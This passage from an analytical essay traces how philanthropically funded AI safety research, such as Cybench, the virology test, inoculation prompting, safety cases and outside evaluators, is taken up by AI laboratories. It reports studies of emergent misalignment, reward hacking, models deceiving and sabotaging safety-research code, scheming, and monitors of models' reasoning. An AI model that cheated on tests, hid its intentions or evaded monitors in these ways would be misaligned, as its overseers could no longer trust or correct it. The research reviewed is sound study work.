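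Grantmakers also have little time for reviews. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. The foundation can move faster as a result, but fewer people examine each grant beforehand, which makes checking afterwards more valuable.

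The most ambitious approach, borrowed from venture capital, is to search for a few very successful grants. If one grant in fifty produces most of the benefit, a funder learns very little from the typical result, and a funder who uses a scoring sheet may reject the unusual proposal that would have mattered most. MATS might well have scored badly in 2019, when it had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

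This is a good argument against funding only safe projects, but it doesn't show that a few successes can prove a programme's value. If a funder makes 50 grants, each with a 1 in 50 chance of being a hit, it has about a 64% chance of at least one hit. A funder half as good at choosing, with a 1 in 100 chance per grant, still has about a 40% chance. A single hit is therefore weak evidence of which funder is better at choosing. The defenders are right that such results are noisy, since the better funder has a 36% chance of finding nothing, but that noise also makes a list of hits unreliable.

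To estimate its success rate, a funder has to count the grants that produced no hit. It also needs some idea of what another funder would have achieved with the same applicants. Hazell claims that funders like Coefficient Giving have a strong record of "counterfactually seeding" organisations and careers. The published reviews can't confirm this because they don't follow rejected applicants.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if funders separated choosing grants from checking their results. A grantmaker could choose by judgement, then write down the chance of a hit and what would count as one in three years. If ten grants each had a 10% chance, one hit would match the forecast, and zero would be only weak evidence against it. Over several hundred grants, though, a funder could see whether the grants it gave a 10% chance were hits about a tenth of the time. Longview Philanthropy, which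 advises large donors, already includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant.

Grantmakers are still asking basic questions about past results. In November 2026, four years after the Future Fund collapsed, Nathan Young asked for specific errors and the most harmful grants in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026). The fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given money away through many individuals in 2022, and Young worried that the field might be returning to that "freewheeling" regranting. He also reminded people that their answers would be public, which may explain why published accounts of failures are so hard to find.

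Three days later Austin Chen published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), which contains questions he had written for a strategy meeting in October and comments from about five people. Chen first asks how likely the frontier laboratories are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that safety funders' wealth depends heavily on AI, so a crash would also shrink the grants that reviewers now count as signs of success. If Resolution's grant had been 80% smaller for that reason, Manifund's method would value the Timaeus stake at about $1.5 million, even though the research would be the same.

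## Citations and test results in developers' safety documents

Funders' reviews contain little evidence that laboratories use the research. System cards and safety frameworks are better sources, because developers write them and have little reason to overstate the value of research that others funded. But a system card can exceed 100 pages and mention outside work in many ways, so anyone tracing the research needs to decide what to count before starting.

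### Searching a system card

The search has five steps:

1. List every test, method and organisation in the card, leaving out the developer's own.
2. Classify each mention by what the developer did with the work.
3. Find the paper behind it and check the acknowledgements for a funder.
4. Look for the matching grant in the funder's database.
5. Search the developer's safety framework for the same test, and for any score that would oblige the developer to act.

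Most mentions fall into one of four classes.

| Mention | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Test run, with a score | A hacking benchmark on which the new model solved 96% of tasks | The developer ran the test at least once |
| Method used | A published way of attacking models, which staff used to look for weaknesses | The developer found the method worth trying |
| Outside evaluator named | A non-profit that tested the model for deception before release | The evaluator had access and shared its findings |
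| Background reading | A footnote to a paper that defines a term | Someone who worked on the card knew of the paper |

Searching for a test only by name will miss some uses. Anthropic calls one virology test "Multimodal virology" in some headings and "VCT" elsewhere. Google DeepMind has reported a test called "SecureBio VMQA", which could be an earlier version of the same questions or a separate set. Anyone tracing the test has to read the descriptions to tell which.

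### Six outside works in one system card

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model has four chapters on safety, covering safeguards, alignment, the safety of agents, and the tests that belong to its safety framework. The headings of those chapters name six outside works or organisations. Five are tests:

- the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which measures social bias
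- a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools
- the virology test
- the harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark
- Cybench, a hacking benchmark.

The sixth is an outside evaluator, Andon Labs. The count excludes Petri, an auditing tool that also appears in the headings, because Anthropic built it.

The count includes no methods or background reading, mostly because these seldom get their own heading. It also leaves out footnotes, works that appear only in the text, and a section on third-party assessments whose heading contains no names. The chapter on general capabilities, where Anthropic reports results on more than 20 outside benchmarks, is excluded too. One of those benchmarks, CyberGym, tests hacking, so another tracer could reasonably count seven works.

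Even a complete list of outside works would not show which ones received grants, because outside works can come from competitors. OpenAI, for example, developed SWE-bench Verified. Of the six works, only Cybench has a confirmed philanthropic safety funder, and checking the funding of the other five would take a separate search for each.

The list also changes quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 still included the bias benchmark and the virology test, but it no longer had a heading for Cybench, and SWE-bench appeared only in the capabilities chapter.

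### Cybench, from a call for proposals to a perfect score

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) held a webinar about its call for new benchmarks for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a web browser. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project, over six months to two years. Experts disagreed about whether agents would soon replace professionals or cause large-scale harm, and existing benchmarks were too easy or too artificial to settle the matter. The foundation hoped that better tests would help researchers agree, and that policymakers could then base safety requirements on that agreement. It also had laboratories in mind. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, describe much "regulatory (and self-regulatory) decision-making" as resting on tests of capability.

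One of the grants, which Open Philanthropy recorded as $2,937,000, went to Stanford University for a benchmark of agents' hacking skills, under the computer scientist Percy Liang. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, dates the award to July 2024 in its record, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Neither record names Cybench. The link comes from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and lists Liang last among its 27 authors.

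Cybench first appeared in August 2024, a month after the award, so much of the work probably came before the grant. Some came later, since the published results include o1-preview, which OpenAI released that September. Open Philanthropy may have promised the money earlier, or the Stanford team may have started without it. The grant may also have paid for other work, so Cybench did not necessarily cost $2.9 million.

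Cybench consists of 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security professionals break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. In one task, an AI agent faces a website that asks for a username and password and then a one-time code. One of the site's files reveals that the username and password are both "admin", and another has a programming error that lets an attacker skip the one-time code. The agent types commands, reads the output and tries again. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't. Cybench also splits tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password, so that an agent can earn partial credit.

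The researchers measured each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In their main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without help. Without help, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

The researchers published the code and tasks so that governments and developers could run them. The British and American AI safety institutes used Cybench, and Anthropic reported results in its cards for Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, often enough to count as routine use. *Section 3*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card's chapter on hacking, gives scores of 89% for Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 came out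 in February 2026, so models took about 18 months to go from 17.5% to a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues had intended the benchmark "to remain relevant for years to come", partly by adding tasks.

These scores are not strictly comparable. The Stanford team gave each model one attempt at each task and at most 15 steps. Anthropic used its own set-up and averaged over 10 or 30 attempts per task. It also left some tasks out, running 39 for Opus 4 and, because of technical constraints, 35 for Mythos Preview. Some of the rise may come from better set-ups, but the omitted tasks can't explain much of it, because Mythos Preview would still have scored 87.5% if it had failed all five it wasn't given.

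Cybench is an easy example to choose because it succeeded. The same call also funded hacking benchmarks at New York University ($2,077,350), the University of Maryland ($1,721,079) and the company Straumli ($400,000). The four grants total about $7.1 million, of which Stanford received 41%. A success rate for the call would have to include the other three grants and those on other subjects.

### The virology test, RE-Bench and StrongREJECT

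The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, many of them with images. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, led its development. Anthropic had run the test on Claude Opus 4 by July 2025 and was still running it on Sonnet 5 in June 2026, when Cybench no longer appeared in the headings. Like Cybench, the VCT has been used routinely. It is harder to establish who funded it. The AI Safety Fund's grant to SecureBio dates from December 2025, too late to have paid for a test that Anthropic was already using. A funder that only matched its list of grantees against a system card would have wrongly credited its grant for the test.

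RE-Bench tests whether AI agents can do the engineering work of AI research, which matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make progress much harder to control. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, published the benchmark in November 2024. By July 2025, Google DeepMind had used it to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro against the part of its safety framework that covers AI research. A benchmark can therefore go from publication to a safety assessment in about eight months, though this may not have been the first use of RE-Bench. To connect the benchmark to a grant, a tracer would have to find out who funded METR's work in 2024.

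StrongREJECT, published in early 2024, measures how well models resist harmful requests, including those that use tricks to get around their safeguards. Open Philanthropy was funding benchmarks at the time, but in April 2024 it clarified that its call excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests. The foundation wanted to know what agents could do when they didn't refuse. StrongREJECT would therefore not have qualified, and anyone tracing its funding would have to start from its acknowledgements.

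### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has already done part of this search. Its AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their safety practices and gives the evidence for each grade. The July 2025 edition includes the tests each company reported for a leading model. A later 2025 edition has more detail on outside evaluators.

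| Company | Outside tests named, July 2025 | Outside evaluators named, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | VCT, Cybench, parts of LAB-Bench (biology) and SWE-bench Verified, a METR task | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| Google DeepMind | SecureBio VMQA, LAB-Bench, Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, RE-Bench | None by name |
| OpenAI | Its own versions of SWE-bench and ProtocolQA (biology) | Nine, including SecureBio, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI |
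| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None by name |
| DeepSeek | None | None |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None | A Chinese government research academy |

The table is good evidence that some laboratories were using outside tests by mid-2025, but three of the seven companies reported no tests of these kinds, and Meta gave almost no detail about its own. Only Anthropic named Cybench. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported other hacking challenges, many of them built in-house. Open Philanthropy's main donors had invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic didn't need that connection to use Cybench, because anyone can download it.

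A company can use more outside work than it discloses. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it pays outside groups to test its models, but it doesn't name them, so a funder whose grantee did the testing would find no mention of the grantee. Companies also influence what evaluators can publish. OpenAI has the final say on which parts of an evaluator's findings go into its system cards, and Google DeepMind's staff write up the findings themselves.

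The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more kinds of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed overall.

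The evidence is more useful than the grades for tracing, because a grade combines many practices and doesn't show who funded any of them. The grades may also make the evidence less reliable over time, since a company that earns credit for outside testing has a reason to name more testers, whether or not their findings affect its decisions. The Institute updates the index about twice a year, so it misses changes between editions, such as the Sonnet 5 card, which came out after the cut-off for the summer edition.

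### Citations in research papers

Citations in research papers are even easier to count than mentions in system cards. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, with 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers divided its citations according to each institution's share of the authors.

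Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities did. Across generative AI research as a whole, company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

Citations of a company's papers show how much other people draw on the company, so this result does not mean that university research goes unused. Measuring a laboratory's use of funded outside research would require looking at the works the laboratory itself cites. The sample of 11 institutions also leaves out non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, which built some of the tests that laboratories use most visibly.

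Citation totals are also a poor measure of use. An academic who mentions a benchmark in a list of related work adds one citation, and so does a laboratory that runs it before every release. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from the companies' publications, which was reasonable for a study of research output, but system cards are where a laboratory is most likely to report running an outside test. A benchmark could therefore have few academic citations and a large role in safety testing, or the reverse.

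A few famous papers can dominate citation totals. Strauss and colleagues found that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised their total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, 17,709, by almost three quarters. The companies' lead is probably larger than the study reports, but it depends heavily on a few papers.

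Citations are more useful for finding cases than for counting. A tracer can collect the papers in which a laboratory's staff cite a funded work, read the sentence around each citation, and classify the citation the same way as a mention in a system card. This takes longer than counting, but it distinguishes laboratories that ran a test from those that only knew about it.

### Whether a score changed a release

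A reported score proves that the developer ran the test, but not that the result changed a release. The best evidence of such a change would be that the developer set a threshold before the test, the score crossed it, and the developer then delayed the release or added a safeguard, saying it would not have done so otherwise.

Cybench fails the first step of this test because Anthropic's safety framework had no formal threshold for hacking at any level when Sonnet 4.6 came out, so no Cybench score could have triggered stronger protections under the policy. As models approached the maximum on its hacking tests, Anthropic said it was prioritizing harder tests and better monitoring for misuse. Cybench may have contributed to this change in plans, along with the other hacking tests, but it was not a change to a release.

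The virology test is a harder case because Anthropic does have thresholds for biological weapons. One is whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Sonnet 5 crossed this threshold. It applied the matching safeguards because the model was broadly more capable than earlier models it had already treated as crossing it. A somewhat lower score on the test would therefore probably not have removed the safeguards. The test may have mattered more when Anthropic first adopted them, so a tracer could look for evidence of its influence there.

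Tests can also influence a decision as a group. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 under the same safety standard as Opus 4.6, largely because it scored no higher on the automated tests. If it had scored well above Opus 4.6 on most of them, the company would have had to examine the risks more fully. But the decision doesn't show that any one benchmark mattered, since the others might have led to the same conclusion.

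A system card can contain many test scores that had little to do with the developer's final judgement. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complained that the company was proceeding "on the basis of vibes". He made a good case for caution, arguing that if a model passes every test for a dangerous ability, the developer should assume it has the ability or find better tests.

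In September 2026, Anthropic announced in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during hacking evaluations. No benchmark score had captured how the models behaved in those tests.

### Why benchmarks leave the most traces

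Five of the six outside works named in the Sonnet 4.6 headings were benchmarks. Benchmarks suit a system card, which is largely a report of test results. A benchmark has a name and produces a number, and staff can download it and run it on each new model without asking permission. A training method is harder to trace because engineers may change it beyond recognition, and a theoretical argument may persuade a manager without appearing in any document.

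Repeated use makes the imbalance worse. Anthropic reported Cybench results in at least four system cards, but it may have decided to adopt the benchmark once and then kept running it out of habit. Anyone tracing use should therefore count each adopted work once and record how long it stayed in use, instead of adding up mentions. A funder that adds up mentions will tend to conclude that benchmarks are its best investment, even though the total mostly reflects how easy they are to see.

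A benchmark's influence can also end quickly. When models reach the top of the scale, the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its hacking tests could no longer track progress or give useful signals about future models. Open Philanthropy can fairly claim that it funded a benchmark, Cybench, that Anthropic used from 2025 until early 2026. It would need new evidence to claim that Cybench still informs Anthropic's judgements, such as a paper showing that a newer test like CyberGym borrowed from it.

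Cybench's short useful life doesn't make the grant a failure. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would warn people if agents were becoming dangerous, and the rise in scores from 17.5% to 100% in 18 months was a clear warning about hacking. The foundation had also worried that scores on a new benchmark might jump too quickly to give much notice. Cybench gave more than a year's notice, which is useful only if laboratories and governments acted during that time.

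Faults in a benchmark are a different problem because they also cast doubt on earlier scores. If some tasks are impossible, every model will score too low, and a dangerous model may look safe. The Stanford team guarded against this by writing a working solution for every task. A model that solves all 35 tasks it attempts also shows that those 35 are possible.

Leaked answers, which raise scores, are a more likely fault in this case. The competitions had published detailed solutions to their challenges, and the Stanford team chose recent tasks so that most models would not have been trained on them. That protection no longer held for Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic trained partly on public internet data up to May 2025, when every Cybench task was at least nine months old. The model's 96% score may partly reflect solutions in its training data, in which case it overstates the model's skill at unfamiliar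 problems. An inflated score on a test of dangerous abilities is safer than a deflated one because it encourages caution, but it weakens the claim that Cybench measured hacking skill for as long as laboratories reported it.

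## Methods and outside reviewers taken up inside the laboratories

System cards contain little about methods, so most evidence that laboratories use a particular method comes from papers by laboratory staff and from company announcements. A citation in either could mean that one researcher read the work or that the company now trains every model differently, so anyone tracing the work's use needs to record how far adoption went.

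### Four grades of adoption

| Grade | Evidence needed | What people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff reproduce the result | A paper or post in which staff repeat the experiment | A citation |
| Staff try the method on an internal model | Results from a model or training run that outsiders can't use | A test on a model anyone can download |
| The laboratory uses it to train or monitor a released model | A statement that names the method and, ideally, the model | A recommendation that developers should use it |
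| Company policy requires it | A dated rule that says who must do what, and a case of someone following it | A proposal or a list of best practices |

In the sequence from grant to risk, reproducing a result or trying it on an internal model counts as a trial, and the other two grades count as routine use. The grades don't always come in order, since a company can write a rule before anyone follows it, and engineers can rely for years on a method that no policy mentions. A high grade doesn't show that the method works. The tracer usually has only the company's word for what happens inside a training run.

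### Narrow bad training that causes broad bad behaviour

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had already released, on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. It also began to respond to questions unrelated to code with malicious advice and answers claiming that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

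In a control experiment that became important later, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that each user asked for it in order to teach a security class. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. What the model learned seemed to depend on both the code and what it implied about the assistant's intentions.

Betley worked at Truthful AI, a small non-profit, and his co-authors included researchers at University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk (a charity) and the UK AI Security Institute. Other researchers followed quickly, and *emergent misalignment* now has its own literature. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists studies that produced the effect in three families of models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips on extreme sports. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe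 the effect as broad "yet uneven" because it varies a good deal from one test question to another.

OpenAI's follow-up appeared in June 2025, four months after the original. Miles Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and also produced it in a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini that lacked the usual safety training and was unavailable to outsiders. They broke the models' internal activity into separate features and compared these before and after the bad training. One feature, which was most active on text about morally dubious characters, largely controlled the effect. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

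This is strong evidence of uptake because OpenAI's researchers named the outside result as their starting point and tried it on an internal model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has changed how it trains or monitors released models. Wang's team suggested that features like this could give early warning of misalignment during training. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it generates, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The similarity doesn't establish a link, because many researchers had worked on reading models' internal activity before Betley's paper. To establish one, OpenAI would need to say that the system looks for the features Wang's team found.

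### Asking for bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it

Inoculation prompting uses the idea behind Betley's classroom experiment. Suppose a company has a set of programming examples in which many of the solutions cheat by hard-coding the answer to the one test they have to pass. Training on these examples teaches the model to program, but also to cheat. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, because the model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The company could pay people to find and remove every bad example. Or it could leave the solutions alone and add a line to each request asking for code that works only on the given test. After training, the company drops the line, and the model cheats less than it would have if it had been trained without it.

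The reason seems to be how surprising each example is to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a cheating solution a 1% probability after an ordinary request and 50% after a request to cheat. Training penalises the model by the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. A smaller penalty puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports several results that fit this explanation but leaves a complete account to future work.

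In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then tried the method on emergent misalignment, including a new version that they produced by training only on odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data removed almost all the broad misalignment in three settings. The models still wrote insecure code or cheated when their training data had taught them to, so in these tests the method only kept the bad behaviour from spreading.

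Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published a second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025, the same month as the first. It targeted the bad habits themselves: cheating on code, agreeing with users who are wrong, writing toxic replies, and relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In one test, they trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, only on cheating solutions. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after this training than before it.

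Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly alter how well it works. One prompt, which told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond". Wichers and colleagues advise developers to pick the prompts that bring out the most bad behaviour in the model before it is trained, because these usually worked best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. This advice is of little use when no prompt brings out the behaviour. In 2026, *Inoculation Adapters* reported that some prompts often failed to do so, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

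In November 2025, Anthropic said that it had been using inoculation prompting in the production training of Claude, and recommended the method as a backstop for cheating that other measures miss. Its researchers had given a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments taken from Claude's own training. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers used inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The evidence of use is the company's own account, and someone tracing the method would still want to know which released models were trained with it, and whether a comparison without it had shown a difference in them.

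Credit is harder to assign, because the transfer looks more like a collaboration than the adoption of outside work. Several of the Wichers paper's authors came through MATS or the Anthropic Fellows programme, which Anthropic pays for. One worked at Redwood Research and two at Anthropic itself. None of the Tan paper's authors were from Anthropic, and most worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Coefficient Giving has funded both MATS and Redwood, so it supported places where some of the authors worked, but an affiliation doesn't show which grant, if any, paid for a paper. Anthropic also helped to develop the method it adopted, and its wording ("had been using") leaves open that its engineers started before either paper came out. Both papers studied a simpler form of training than the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment.

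### Safety cases, from 2024 papers to OpenAI's training rules

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation wrote safety cases long before anyone applied the idea to frontier AI. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out how an AI developer might write one, for example by arguing that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that it is capable but trustworthy. In October, Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed how companies and governments could use safety cases. In November, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, many of them at Apollo Research, worked out what a safety case would need to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. Apollo, then funded largely by grants, listed safety cases among the main work of its evaluations team in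 its *18-month update* (2024).

OpenAI took up the idea publicly on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard, since each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

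OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that a second member of staff must write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. The guidelines have a large gap, though. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

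By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as something it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among new processes that "slow the pace of model releases". This comes close to a requirement in company policy. A published safety case, with the dissent report and the decision that followed, would show whether staff are meeting it.

The connection to the 2024 papers is plausible but loose. OpenAI presented safety cases as a practice from other safety-critical industries, and its staff could have borrowed the idea directly from those industries or from Google DeepMind, which had written safety cases into its own framework in early 2025. The Hugging Face incident also gave OpenAI an urgent reason to act, regardless of the papers. The papers may have mattered most in the details, such as which claims a safety case about scheming has to prove.

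Apollo's influence is easier to trace here. On 8 November 2026 it published a post on the "four claims every safety case must make" about scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists among its latest work. Eight days later OpenAI signed an agreement for Apollo to assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is good evidence that OpenAI's own assessments have adopted Apollo's way of dividing up the problem. It doesn't show that the post persuaded OpenAI, because the two organisations must already have been negotiating and the post may describe terms they had discussed.

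### From testing finished models to working on site

Laboratories can also use outside reviewers by letting them examine their models or safety work. Most outside evaluators began by testing models shortly before release. METR has tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4 in 2023, and Apollo has since o1 in 2024. OpenAI controlled much of what they could report. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

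OpenAI accidentally let automated graders see some models' written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. Redwood Research later reviewed the company's analysis of the damage, mostly agreed with it, and offered to do the same for other laboratories. OpenAI's September guidelines include a rule against letting graders see this reasoning, but it would be hard to credit Redwood's review for the rule because it follows directly from the mistake.

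The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident went further because the reviewers worked on site. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had two days at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

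OpenAI had paused some training, tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring by 19 August, a week before the investigators published their report. The investigators may have shared findings with OpenAI earlier, but the incident alone could explain these changes. For a funder of Redwood, the investigation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI valued the expertise of Redwood's staff, but much weaker evidence that their conclusions changed OpenAI's practice.

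A separate pilot, a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, gives better evidence that METR and Redwood's work was used. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards and that the findings helped to strengthen those safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose that it had done so.

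### The November 2026 agreements

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators working inside the company access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which have different tasks and are not all grant-funded charities.

| Organisation | Form and funding | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
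|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit that takes no payment for evaluations | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation with a monitoring product; early grants | Assess the four claims about subversion | Models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to |
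| Transluce | Non-profit | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Company backed by venture capital | Study the inside of models during training, to find and fix problems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, with access to training code and data, some training records and intermediate versions of models. They will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but thezvi quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI can't do this simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal weakens its case. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another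 way, and it may report when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, where the reviewers couldn't disclose the removals. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) noted that readers may still be unable to check the conclusions if OpenAI withholds the supporting evidence.

Critics object that none of this is what Altman promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages or talk freely to staff, and the projects are short. METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Balesni, who had since joined OpenAI and then left, recalled asking colleagues about the negotiations over access, "Why are we having these conversations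 at all?" He thought the pledge should already have settled the matter. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an investigation can't be independent if the company decides much of what the investigators see.

OpenAI replies that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet agreed on norms for this kind of work. It calls the agreements a first phase. Laboratories also worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. That worry can justify escorts and locked-down devices, but it is a poor reason for a laboratory to choose which employees an assessor may question. The access falls short of the pledge, as the critics say, but the assessors can study training runs and unreleased models, which outsiders testing a nearly finished product could not.

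OpenAI was also under outside pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week. A funder that traces the agreements back to its own grants has to allow for the possible influence of both the accord and the lawsuit.

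### Who pays the reviewers

Grants explain the presence of these four organisations to very different degrees. METR depends on donations, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them for evaluations, research and engineering. This support has some value, and a laboratory could withdraw it. Redwood, which took part in the summer's work but not in the November agreements, has large grants from Coefficient Giving.

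Grants, including the one through Manifund, helped pay for Apollo's early work. Apollo now also sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents. Its philanthropic funders deserve some credit for building an organisation that OpenAI chose to let in, but less for each new contract as Apollo's commercial income grows. Apollo will also be judging OpenAI's monitoring while selling its own, which gives it both expertise and a commercial interest in the subject.

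Goodfire's work is the hardest to call independent review. Its investors include Anthropic, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire turned down the approach. thezvi thinks its project closely resembles contract work for OpenAI. The project may still make the models safer, but a charity that counted all four agreements as results of safety grants would be claiming credit for a company that investors funded.

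### Cheap, useful or safer

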